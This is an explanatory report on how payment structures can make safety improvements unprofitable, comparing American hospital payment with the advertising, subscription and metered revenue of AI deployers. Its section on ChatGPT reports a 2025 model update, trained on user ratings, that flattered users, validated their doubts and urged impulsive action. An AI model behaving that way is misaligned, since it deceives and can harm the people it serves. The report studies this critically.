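# When safety improvements cost deployers revenue, and which payment structures reverse that

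## How hospitals and AI deployers are paid

A safety measure can cost an organisation money to put in place and then reduce its income once it works. Health economists know this problem best from American hospitals, where common ways of paying for care have rewarded treatment, including treatment of harm that the hospital itself caused. Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) products now face a similar problem. American healthcare has spent decades trying other ways to pay, and the question here is whether any of them has a counterpart that would make safety financially worthwhile for an AI company.

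When a hospital cuts its rate of infections after surgery, patients go home sooner and it bills for fewer extra days, scans and repeat operations. This can leave the hospital worse off financially, because surgical complications have raised the profit margin per case in some American hospitals.

If a chatbot flatters people and keeps them talking late into the night, the company can train it to disagree more often and to suggest a break. Some people will then use it less, as reportedly happened to OpenAI in 2025 with a safer model for ChatGPT. If advertising pays for the chatbot, lower use reduces the company's income.

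### Contribution margin and the shortfall

For both hospitals and AI deployers, the relevant figure is the contribution margin, which is revenue minus the costs that vary with each case or user. This margin first covers fixed costs, such as a building or the training of a model, and the rest is profit.

A hypothetical hospital performs 100 operations a year. A routine operation brings in $20,000 and costs $12,000 in drugs, supplies and nursing hours, for a contribution margin of $8,000. Five patients develop an infection, and each of those cases brings in $32,000 and costs $21,000, for a margin of $11,000. The hospital's total contribution margin for the year is 95 × $8,000 plus 5 × $11,000, or $815,000.

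Now the hospital spends $5,000 on a prevention programme that stops four of the five infections. It keeps 99 × $8,000 plus 1 × $11,000, less the $5,000, which comes to $798,000. The hospital is $17,000 worse off. That amount is the shortfall, the least that a payment structure must make up before the programme is worth adopting on financial grounds. (The sum assumes that nobody is waiting for the beds. A full hospital could use the freed days for new operations and might come out ahead.)

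The insurer pays $12,000 less for each of the four patients, saving $48,000, which is nearly three times the hospital's loss. Health economists call it the wrong-pockets problem when one party pays for a safety measure and another keeps the benefit. This report calls it "split savings" below. The insurer's saving is large enough to leave both sides better off if some arrangement moves part of it to the hospital.

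### The units of payment in American healthcare

Payment structures differ mainly in the unit that triggers a payment. The smaller the unit, the more often extra care brings in extra money.

The smallest is fee-for-service, a separate payment for each visit, test, drug or procedure. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, notes in *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) that revenue under fee-for-service rises with the volume of billable services. The invented hospital above was paid this way, so each infection brought it another $12,000.

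Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, pays most hospitals a fixed rate per inpatient stay. The rate reflects the average national cost of treating similar patients, whatever a particular patient costs. With few exceptions, Medicare pays nothing extra for individual items, according to *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme. Medicare pays physicians separately, using a fee schedule, so a surgeon can be paid fee-for-service while the hospital gets a fixed rate for the same stay.

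MedPAC's *Hospital acute inpatient services payment system* (2024) sets out how Medicare builds the rate; MedPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment. The calculation starts from a national base rate. Medicare adjusts part of it for local wages: 66% of the base where wages are above the national average, 62% elsewhere. It then multiplies the result by a weight for the patient's diagnosis group, a category of cases that cost roughly the same to treat. In simplified form:

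payment = base rate × (wage share × wage index + 1 − wage share) × group weight

With a hypothetical base rate of $7,000, a wage index of 1.10 that raises that rate by 6.6%, and a weight of 2.0, the hospital receives $7,000 × 1.066 × 2.0, or about $14,900. Medicare pays more to teaching hospitals, to hospitals with many poor patients and for extremely costly stays. It pays a daily rate for some patients who are transferred early to another facility.

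The diagnosis group depends on the main diagnosis, the procedure and any complications. If an infection moves the invented patient into a group with a weight of 2.8, the payment rises to about $20,900. A fixed rate per stay therefore pays the hospital nothing extra for each additional test but, on the formula alone, can still pay it more for a complication. The hospital can also collect a second payment if the patient is readmitted.

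A bundled payment closes that second gap. It is one fixed price for a defined course of treatment, regardless of the services provided. For a hip replacement, it might cover the operation, the surgeon's fee, the rehabilitation and any return to hospital in the following month. If an infection adds $9,000 to the cost, the providers who share the payment absorb it. They still earn more by taking on more courses of treatment, so a bundle gives them no reason to avoid an unnecessary hip replacement.

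The largest unit is the global budget, a fixed sum for all care of a population, or all services of a hospital, over a year. Maryland's hospitals have worked under such budgets since 2014. Capitation is similar but pays a fixed sum for each enrolled person. Under a strict global budget, the invented hospital's revenue is the same with five infections as with one. Each prevented infection saves it $9,000 in variable costs, so the prevention programme gains it $31,000 instead of losing it $17,000. The danger is that the hospital also saves money when it withholds care that a patient needs.

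Two other arrangements can be added to these payment units without changing them. Pay-for-performance adds bonuses or deductions based on measured quality. Shared savings lets a provider keep part of what its payer saves, which in the hypothetical case would be part of the insurer's $48,000.

Below, "fee-for-service" means a separate payment for each service. American officials also use "fee-for-service Medicare" as the name of the traditional government-run programme, to distinguish it from the private plans that many older people choose instead. That programme, despite its name, pays hospitals a fixed rate per inpatient stay.

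### Who pays hospitals

Patients pay for little of their hospital care directly. Most of the money comes from a third party, usually Medicare, Medicaid or a private insurer. Medicaid, which the states run with federal help, covers people on low incomes, and its terms vary from state to state. Private insurers cover most working-age people, usually through an employer, and negotiate prices with each hospital or hospital group.

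Unlike the other two, Medicare sets its terms once for the whole country. In 2024 the traditional programme and its beneficiaries spent $185 billion on hospital inpatient and outpatient services, according to MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026). In a presentation to MedPAC on inpatient care alone, Binkowski, Fout and colleagues (2026) counted 6.5 million stays at 3,095 hospitals and $104.6 billion in payments, an average of about $16,000 a stay. Few hospitals could give up that income, so they adapt when Medicare changes its unit of payment.

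Until 1983 Medicare largely reimbursed hospitals for what they reported spending. Congress then replaced that method with fixed rates per stay based on diagnosis groups, and many Medicaid programmes and private insurers later adopted versions of those groups. Medicare still uses the older method for some hospitals in areas with few patients. *Medicare Hospital Payment Models* (2026), a guide from the Arkansas Center for Health Improvement (ACHI), gives the example of a service that Medicare first estimates will cost $3,000. When the hospital later reports a true cost of $4,000, Medicare raises its total payment to $3,960. A hospital paid this way has little to gain or lose financially from a complication, and little reason to hold down other costs.

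Medicare, however, sets payment rules only for its own patients. A hospital may receive a fixed rate for one patient and a percentage of its list price for the next, so a reform by one payer can leave the old incentive in place for patients with other coverage.

### How AI deployers earn money

A deployer is the organisation that offers an AI system to users or customers, whether or not it built the model. It charges users, business customers and advertisers in four main ways, often several at once. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), for instance, lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based access as the company's sources of income.

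**Advertising.** ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States in February 2026. They appear below answers on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) rules out ads on more expensive plans and near topics such as health and mental health. Advertisers bid in an auction and pay per view or per click. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. By October 2026, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

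Under a **flat subscription**, the user pays a fixed monthly fee. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that ChatGPT Go cost $8 a month in the US at its January launch, $12 less than Plus. Go is a hybrid, since its subscribers also see ads. Most users pay nothing. DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites 800 million weekly users in October 2025, of whom a reported 35 million, or about 4%, subscribed to Plus or Pro.

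Under **metered pricing**, the customer pays by quantity used, usually counted in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 went on sale on November 9, 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). A task that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $2.40 at those prices.

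Under **per-result pricing**, the customer pays only when the system reaches a defined result. Intercom, a customer-service software company, adopted this pricing in 2023 for its support agent Fin, charging $0.99 for each request the agent resolved. When an attempt fails or the agent hands it to a human, the deployer still pays for the computing but earns no revenue.

Why the choice matters for safety is easiest to see in a formula. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, treat ads as a price that users pay in attention. For a given group of users, their model of a platform's revenue comes to:

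ad revenue = price of attention × ad load × time per user × number of users

subscription revenue = monthly fee × number of users

Ad load is the time spent on ads per unit of time spent on content. The model describes social media, but it applies reasonably well to chatbots, with conversations in place of scrolling. If a safety feature cuts time per user by 10% without driving anyone away, ad revenue falls by 10%, assuming ad prices and ad load stay the same. Subscription revenue stays the same because it falls only when people cancel, and the deployer's computing bill goes down.

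Advertising income therefore depends directly on engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. So does metered income, which is charged by the token, and there the sums are already large. According to the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by consumption (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Serving tokens to customers cost it $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Leaving other variable costs aside, each dollar of usage lost because a model is cautious would cost the company about 85 cents of contribution margin. The invented hospital would lose far less per dollar, because it kept only a quarter of the extra revenue from each infection.

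### Developers and deployers

The developer of a model is the organisation that trains it, and the same company is often also the deployer. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and deploys them there. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* also describes a platform that other businesses use to build the models into their own products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* explains that Anthropic offers Claude to organisations on its Enterprise plan and sells access to outside software makers, both directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

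When the developer and deployer are separate companies, the same safety measure can hurt one and help the other. For example, a firm might run a support agent on another company's model, paying the developer by the token and charging its own customers by the result. If the firm makes the agent double-check every refund, the agent uses more tokens, which raises the deployer's costs and the developer's revenue. The deployer then has a financial reason to skip the check, and changing what the developer may charge would affect that incentive only indirectly.

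### The missing third-party payer

An insurer is useful to a reformer because it pays for the harm, and so gains when harm falls, and because it has a say in the terms on which the hospital is paid. Most consumer AI has no party in that position. Free users provide their attention but don't negotiate terms, and subscribers can do little to influence the deployer except cancel.

Like Medicare, advertisers pay for a service that somebody else uses, but they receive no bill when a conversation goes badly for the user. They worry about where their ads appear, so OpenAI keeps ads away from unsafe conversations and lets some advertisers exclude phrases. Those controls change where the ad appears without changing the conversation. OpenAI also designs the auction in which advertisers bid, whereas Medicare, the payer, designs its own price list.

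Businesses that buy AI for their staff or customers come closer to the insurer's position, and they account for a growing share of revenue. OpenAI's finance chief told investors in August 2026 that the company now earns more from enterprise customers than from consumers, according to a CNBC report cited in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). Such customers can bargain over price, and many of Anthropic's can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. But each negotiates its own contract, and no buyer of AI sets the unit of payment for thousands of deployers at once, as Medicare does for hospitals.

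## Why hospitals lost money by preventing harm

A single sum shows whether a safety measure pays, and it has the same form for a hospital and for an AI deployer:

change in profit = change in revenue − change in variable cost − cost of running the measure + payment or penalty tied to harm

The last term is positive when somebody rewards the adopter for causing less harm, or when the measure spares it a fine. If the total is negative, its size is the shortfall. The invented hospital that prevented four infections got no payment for the improvement, so its terms are:

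−$48,000 + $36,000 − $5,000 + $0 = −$17,000

An insurer could close that gap by paying the hospital $4,250 for each infection it prevented, and would still keep $7,750 of the $12,000 it saved. An AI deployer's variable cost is mostly computing. When computing costs little relative to the price, as it does for Anthropic, the savings on computing offset very little of the lost revenue.

A hospital's profit or loss on a safety improvement includes only its own gains and losses over a limited period, so it leaves out gains to patients and other organisations and any gains that come later. American hospitals have lost money on better care in four ways: they lost the revenue from treating the harm they prevented, the savings went to an insurer, the savings came years later, or their own costs did not fall.

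### Lost billable care

Eappen and colleagues (2013), in *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances*, measured the first two terms in the accounts of a nonprofit system of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. They grouped all 34,256 inpatient surgical discharges from 2010 by type of operation and used diagnosis and procedure codes to identify the 1,820 patients (5.3%) who had one or more major complications after surgery. On average, the hospitals earned about twice as much contribution margin on these patients as on those without major complications.

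| Payer | Share of patients | Margin with a complication | Margin without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 40% | $55,953 | $16,936 | +$39,017 |
| Medicare | 45% | $3,629 | $1,880 | +$1,749 |
| All patients | 100% | $15,726 | $7,642 | +$8,084 |

Another 4% of patients were on Medicaid, and 6% paid for themselves. For both groups, the hospitals instead earned less when something went wrong.

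Whether a hospital gains or loses money from a complication depends on the payer, because the extra nursing, drugs and theatre time are much the same whoever the insurer is, while the extra revenue varies widely. Private contracts often pay by the day or as a percentage of the hospital's list prices, so a longer stay with more procedures adds revenue. Medicare's fixed rate can also rise with a complication, and in these hospitals the rise slightly exceeded the extra cost. Medicaid tends to pay less for the same case, and an uninsured patient may pay only a fraction of any bill, so the hospital bears most of the extra cost.

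Two hospitals with identical infection rates can therefore get opposite financial results from the same prevention programme. Eappen and colleagues concluded, as quoted by HealthDay, that most American hospitals might do worse financially by reducing complications, while "safety net" hospitals, which mainly treat Medicaid and uninsured patients, might do better. Even a very small share of private patients can make prevention unprofitable, though. Suppose 10% of a hospital's complications occur in private patients, 30% in Medicare patients and 60% in Medicaid or uninsured patients. At the margins above, the private and Medicare cases bring in about $4,400 per complication, averaged over all complications. Prevention would make money only if each Medicaid or uninsured case lost the hospital more than about $7,400, before counting the cost of the programme.

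These figures come from one hospital system in one year, and the study is observational. Patients who develop complications are often older and sicker when they arrive, and many would have had long, expensive stays anyway. The $39,017 therefore probably overstates what a hospital gives up by preventing one privately insured patient's complication. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about $20,000 to $50,000. The margins are accounting averages, which depend on how the finance department sorted its costs into fixed and variable.

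Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle lost a different kind of billable care, tests and consultations that did not help its patients. *Better, Faster, More Affordable* (Kenney, 2011) recounts that in 2004 the insurer Aetna warned the hospital that its high costs might exclude it from an important network. Robert Mecklenburg, then chief of medicine, went to see Starbucks, one of the employers Aetna served, and learned that back pain was a large cost to the company. The hospital then examined its own back-pain care and found that 85% of the patients had no complicating condition, and that physical therapy was the only treatment with good evidence for those patients.

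The clinic began offering same-day appointments with a physical therapist and a physician working as a pair. Patients had previously waited 31 days on average. Under the new system, 94% went back to work on the day of the visit or the day after.

Within a year, the share of patients who had an MRI scan fell from 15.4% to 10%. The clinic had been making about $100 on each case and now lost about $200, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Econlib (2007) excerpts. Lean Blog's *Trying to Reduce Hospital Overprocessing* (2007) quotes the same article as saying that each scan avoided saved Aetna and the employers around $850 and cost Virginia Mason about $450 in profit.

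The drop in scans can't explain much of the loss, though retellings focus mostly on it. If both sets of figures describe the same patients, 5.4 fewer scans per 100 patients at $450 each accounts for about $24 of the $300 fall per patient. The rest presumably came from specialist visits that patients no longer needed, and from extra time with therapists at rates that did not cover the cost.

*Medical Center Ups the Quality of Care, but May Have Lowered Revenues* (Crepet, 2007) reports that Aetna and the employers agreed to pay more for some of the unprofitable services. Aetna raised its physical therapy rate from $42 to $49 per 15 minutes, according to Evidence In Motion's *A PR Campaign we can get our hands around*. The extra $7 would cover a $200 loss only after about seven hours of therapy per patient, which is a lot for uncomplicated back pain. Virginia Mason faced the same problem with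 patients who had other insurers, and they brought in more than 90% of its revenue.

The clinic extended the approach to headaches, breast complaints and joint pain anyway. HealthExec's *System-wide quality definition can lead to improved outcomes* reports a 23.4% fall in the clinic's rate of lower-back MRI. The clinic later used software that rejected any MRI order that didn't meet a list of criteria, according to PBS's *Rooting Out Waste in Health Care by Taking Cue From Toyota*.

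### Split savings

When a hospital bills less, the insurer saves money, so the hospital's loss and the insurer's saving usually occur together. But a provider can miss out on the savings it creates even when it loses no billing. When Virginia Mason's doctors stopped prescribing too many migraine pills and the most expensive brand of reflux drug, the hospital received none of the money saved on medicines.

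The clearest account of how savings were split comes from Intermountain Healthcare, a nonprofit hospital system based in Utah. *Creating the Best Medical Result at the Lowest Necessary Cost* (James, 2016) shows who gained and who lost money when Intermountain changed its care for about 110 babies a year who were born after more than 33 weeks of pregnancy and had trouble breathing. Brent James, a physician, was Intermountain's chief quality officer.

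Staff began treating these babies at the hospital where they were born, using gentle air pressure through the nose to keep the lungs' air sacs from collapsing, along with oxygen and sometimes a drug that helps keep the lungs open. The share of babies transferred to a newborn intensive care unit fell from 78% to 18%. The number who went on a ventilator fell by more than three quarters, according to a New York Times passage in Lean Blog's *NY Times on Standardization, Deming, and Lean Principles in Healthcare* (2009).

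| Party | Annual gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Intermountain's associated health plan | +$388,479 |
| Medicaid | +$278,368 |
| Other commercial insurers | +$205,886 |
| Hospitals of birth | +$469,235 |
| Transport staff | −$49,421 |
| Hospital with intensive care | −$748,638 |

The payers gained $872,733 between them, while the hospitals and transport service together lost $328,824. James told the New York Times, "We got screwed pretty badly on that." If the payers' saving equals the revenue that the providers gave up, the providers' own costs fell by about $544,000. The new treatment was much cheaper overall, but it left the system that introduced it worse off.

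Intermountain's associated health plan, however, saved $388,479 on these babies, which more than offset the providers' loss and left the group as a whole about $60,000 ahead. A hospital system with no insurance arm would have borne the full loss. Even within Intermountain, the gains and losses were unevenly distributed. The hospitals where the babies were born came out ahead, while the intensive care unit lost about $750,000 a year, which gave its managers a financial reason to object.

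By contrast, James credits another Intermountain programme, for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), with adding $719,258 to operating income in 2013. Mortality among patients moved from emergency rooms to intensive care fell from 20.2% to 8.0%. In every year that James lists, the income gain is about 55% of the cost reduction, so it looks like a modelled share rather than a measured change in income.

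The same percentage appears in *Written Testimony of Brent C. James, MD, MStat* (James, 2018), given to a US Senate committee. James estimated how much of the money saved by better care returns to the provider that paid for the improvement. Under fee-for-service it is about 5%, essentially what the provider saves by getting its own supplies and labour more cheaply. A fixed payment per case raises it to about 55%, because the provider also keeps the savings from avoiding injuries and using fewer tests and drugs during a stay. The remaining 45% comes mostly from treating fewer cases, and a provider keeps that part only if it takes on financial risk, for example through shared savings or a fixed sum per person. Many of the inputs are James's own estimates, so the percentages are rough, but the ranking of the payment methods is probably right.

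Intermountain did not go back to its old practice. In 2010 its finance chief asked the system to hold healthcare cost growth to one percentage point above consumer inflation. Clinical leaders launched five large quality projects to reach that goal. Over the next four years, operating costs were $688 million below forecast, a 13% reduction. James later argued publicly for capitation.

### Delayed benefit

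A provider can also lose out on a saving it is entitled to keep because the saving takes too long to arrive. *The Business Case for Quality* (Leatherman, Berwick and colleagues, 2003) examined such cases in diabetes care, smoking cessation, cholesterol drugs and workplace wellness. Under its definition, which *Demonstrating the Business Case for Quality in Medicaid* reproduces, a business case exists when the organisation that invests gets a financial return within a reasonable time, after discounting. Benefits to patients or society don't count.

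The Commonwealth Fund (2003), a foundation that supported the study, gives figures for the medical programmes. Henry Ford Health System in Detroit paid for closer monitoring of patients on statins, which lower cholesterol, and the share who reached their target rose from 53% to 84%. The heart attacks this prevents would have happened many years later, when another provider may be looking after the patient. In Seattle, the Group Health Cooperative ran a programme that cut smoking by 30% but could not identify a predictable return on its sizable investment.

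One of the two diabetes programmes at HealthPartners in Minneapolis and Independent Health in Buffalo was projected to bring its health plan a net benefit of $75 per patient over ten years. Savings would exceed costs by about $1,500 in the tenth year alone, so, ignoring discounting, the plan must have expected to be about $1,425 out of pocket on each patient at the end of year nine. Americans often change insurers when they change jobs, and if a patient left before the tenth year, the plan would have paid for the programme but missed that year's savings.

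Employers are the natural investors in workplace wellness because they pay for their workers' health insurance and bear the cost of absences. They can save on both, which a hospital can't, but they lose any later savings when a worker leaves.

Medicare receives much of the delayed savings, since it insures nearly everyone from the age of 65. Leatherman and colleagues suggested that it pay for prevention in younger people and for the care of diabetes and high cholesterol in middle age. The payer that eventually benefits would then bear the cost, but Medicare would have to spend money on people it does not yet insure.

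### Fixed costs and the refilled bed

When care improves, a hospital's costs often fall by less than its managers expect. James estimates that more than half of all savings from better care take the form of unused capacity, such as empty beds and unfilled appointments. The hospital still pays for the building, the scanners and most of the staff.

Eappen and colleagues also calculated total margin, which charges each patient a share of fixed costs. On that measure, the hospitals lost $6,422 on each surgical patient with a complication and made $1,013 on each patient without one. The difference between the two measures implies that the accountants assigned about $22,100 of fixed costs to each complicated case and $6,600 to each routine one. Those costs remain when a patient avoids a complication and goes home early, so the hospital gets the profit that total margin suggests only if it closes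 the bed or fills it with another patient.

*The Business Case for Health-Care Quality Improvement* (2013), by Swensen, Dilling and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, a large nonprofit medical group, argues that hospitals should admit other patients to the beds that preventing harm frees up. According to the paper, one bed can hold on average six patients with a hospital-acquired infection in a quarter, or 18 without. At a hypothetical hospital's margins, the six infected patients would bring in $66,000 and the 18 routine patients $144,000, so a full hospital with a waiting list would gain a great deal from prevention.

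Three uninfected patients take the place of each infected one, so refilling the bed earns more unless a complicated case earns over three times as much as a routine one. In the hospitals that Eappen and colleagues studied, the ratio was 1.9 for Medicare and 2.1 across all patients, so refilling would have earned clearly more. For private insurance it was 3.3. Six private patients with complications would have brought in about $336,000 and 18 without about $305,000, so a hospital with a queue of privately insured patients might still have earned slightly more from the complications. The two options are better treated as roughly equal, because the replacement rate and the earnings come from different hospitals and the surgical complications were not all infections. Even a full hospital, then, was not guaranteed to earn more by preventing harm.

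The gain also depends on beds being what limits the number of patients. A hospital short of surgeons or operating theatres gains little from a free bed. One hospital can refill its beds by drawing patients from its neighbours, but a whole region can do so only if it has enough untreated patients. Swensen and colleagues make the gain conditional on sufficient demand and concede that there is little evidence of better care improving the bottom line nationally or regionally. They also note that Virginia Mason had no business case for its back-pain work until it negotiated better payment for physical therapy.

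Hospitals' own accounts are encouraging but incomplete. Mayo estimated that its improvement work returned at least five dollars for each dollar spent, and about $46 million a year on a three-year average. Of that yearly total, $25 to $30 million was "soft" savings, which include freed capacity that may not earn money. Mayo left out projects that returned less than $100,000 and called this conservative, but the rule also excludes every project that lost money. Mayo found the effects on revenue hardest to estimate. When it halved one type of bloodstream infection over three years, it counted $1 million a year in avoided costs but did not subtract lost revenue, though some payers would have paid extra for those infections.

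Mayo's work on hip and knee replacements is more convincing. Medicare pays a fixed rate for these operations, and Mayo was losing money on every surgeon's cases. After the surgeons agreed on a standard way of working, the average stay fell from 3.8 days to 2.7 and each surgeon's cases at least broke even. The hospital benefited even without refilling the freed beds, because its revenue per case stayed the same while its costs fell.

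### Whether money was the obstacle

These studies establish fairly well that some hospitals stood to lose money by preventing harm, but they give much less evidence on whether hospitals held back for that reason. Eappen and colleagues measured an incentive in the accounts and did not observe anyone turning down a prevention programme. The Harvard Gazette's *Patients with surgical complications provide greater hospital profit-margins* (2013) reports that Atul Gawande, the surgeon and senior author of the study, said people had not recognised how large the extra profit from harm was. If managers didn't know the figure, they could hardly have weighed it against patients' safety, though they may have known in a general way that full beds bring in revenue.

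Virginia Mason's doctors were salaried and had no direct financial reason to order scans, but many had got into the habit. The hospital's accounts would not have exposed the habit because the scans made money, and unprofitable habits probably get noticed sooner. The threat of losing Aetna's patients finally prompted a review, so financial pressure helped start the reform even though the reform then lost the hospital money.

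Virginia Mason and Intermountain both went ahead despite the losses, so a shortfall does not always stop adoption. But the two are a poor sample. They are famous because they acted and published the results, and a hospital that made the same calculation and dropped the idea would not appear in this literature.

People who worked on the problem disagreed about the cause. James told the Senate that most providers were not pursuing savings from better care, primarily because payment was misaligned, but he also listed doctors' reliance on memory and personal expertise among the main drivers of waste. Swensen and colleagues blame a mistaken belief that quality cannot pay. The Institute of Medicine's *Creating a Business Case for Quality Improvement and Quality Improvement Research* summarises a 2007 workshop where the co-chair, Thomas Boat, pointed to limited resources and to hospitals' preference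 for highly visible technology programmes. Limited resources are partly a financial cause, but they would slow adoption even of profitable measures.

On this evidence, finances were one of several real obstacles, but nobody had measured how much they mattered. Stronger evidence has to come from payers that changed how they paid providers and then watched what the providers did. Medicare did this when it included dialysis drugs in a single price, and Maryland did it when it gave its hospitals fixed annual budgets.

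## Why engagement-funded products lose money on safety features

A hospital that prevents an infection loses the payment for treating it. A chatbot company earns from use rather than from harm directly, but some of the harm that chatbots do comes with heavy use. A safety feature that shortens or discourages conversations can therefore lower the company's income too.

### From a safety feature to lost income

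Suppose a chatbot starts interrupting very long conversations to suggest a break. Some users stop, and the company loses the ads it would have placed under the remaining answers. Some also come back less often over the following weeks, because the interruption annoyed them or because the habit weakened, which loses the company more ads. It loses subscription revenue too, because subscribers who rarely open the app are more likely to cancel and free users who drift away don't subscribe.

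When the adoption calculation used for hospitals is applied to safety features in engagement-funded products, the change in revenue is negative, and the payment or penalty tied to harm is usually zero.

How much revenue a company loses on a safety feature depends on how narrowly it targets the feature. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about mental health, so a conversation with a user in crisis may bring in no advertising revenue, and steering that user towards help costs the company little. Training the chatbot to agree less with all users costs more because it changes the ordinary conversations where ads appear.

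Even a narrow safety feature may have to reach some of the users who bring in the most revenue. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a correlation, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Heavy users see the most ads either way, so the direction of cause hardly matters for the company's income.

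Safety and revenue also conflicted when Meta limited how much revenue it would give up to act against scam advertisers and when Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats. The same conflict arises whenever an agent billed by the token stops a task early. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT in 2025 shows in more detail how this conflict develops.

### The update that won its user tests

GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024, owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they picked. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people who worked on the model describe the method. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on tests of science or reasoning,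 but the public liked them far more than the developers expected. One person who worked on the model called the increase in daily users a "'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that overusing the method could make the model unsafe.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had also been trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Training adjusts a model towards answers that score well on several reward signals, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. When OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, the results suggested that they liked it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and it released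 the update because of the positive user results.

OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. The company says the model had been validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, and that the launch was the wrong decision.

OpenAI itself acknowledges the central fact, that good user numbers outweighed testers' doubts, but other details come from unnamed employees. Four told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that test users were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. But OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, so it is unclear how specific the warning was.

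The episode complicates the claim that flattery pays. People in a short test had liked the update, but the wider public found it absurd within a weekend. Vocal users ridiculed it, and one got it to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days and went back to a version from late March. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, soon said that the last couple of updates, which included the March one, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding, so a milder form of flattery remained the default until August.

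### The safer model and the Code Orange

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

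Many users disliked GPT-5 and called it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed the older models on launch day, which set off what the technology newsletter Platformer called the largest user backlash in the company's history. Within days, OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers.

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The reporters paraphrased his statement about the safer version, so "safer" may be their word.

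Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports the same 5% goal. It adds that making the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement, but names no source for this. Its author discloses that their partner works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Neither article says how much use fell.

The slowdown in ChatGPT's growth and its later recovery each have at least two explanations. Google's competing chatbot, Gemini, was growing at the same time, from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Early in 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that ChatGPT's slowdown began with the release of GPT-5, and that users complained about its colder personality and a smaller improvement in ability than they had expected. OpenAI's leaders later told investors that growth had recovered with two updates, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and also better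 at office work. A colder model is also not necessarily safer, since it can still agree with a user's delusion.

The reports support the narrower conclusion that managers believed they had lost users by making the model safer and treated this as urgent. In December Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o flattering. According to the Journal report in Low, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from it. The company also says it changed its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence. In October it had made answers that fell short of its guidance on mental-health conversations 65% less frequent, so it was working on safety and growth at once.

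ChatGPT carried no ads in October 2025 and most of its users paid nothing, so a free user who left would have saved OpenAI money on computing that month. The company still wanted to keep those users, presumably because some would later subscribe, investors judged it partly on growth, and it was already developing ads.

### Promises about time, and the arrival of ads

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says that the company watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. An opinion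 column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged the promise about time harder to keep than those about how ads look and how the company uses personal data.

Even if OpenAI keeps the promise, it covers only one factor in advertising revenue. Revenue also rises with the number of people who come back, which OpenAI openly tracks and which the reported 5% goal was meant to raise. If people find a model cold, fewer may come back, even if the typical session stays the same length.

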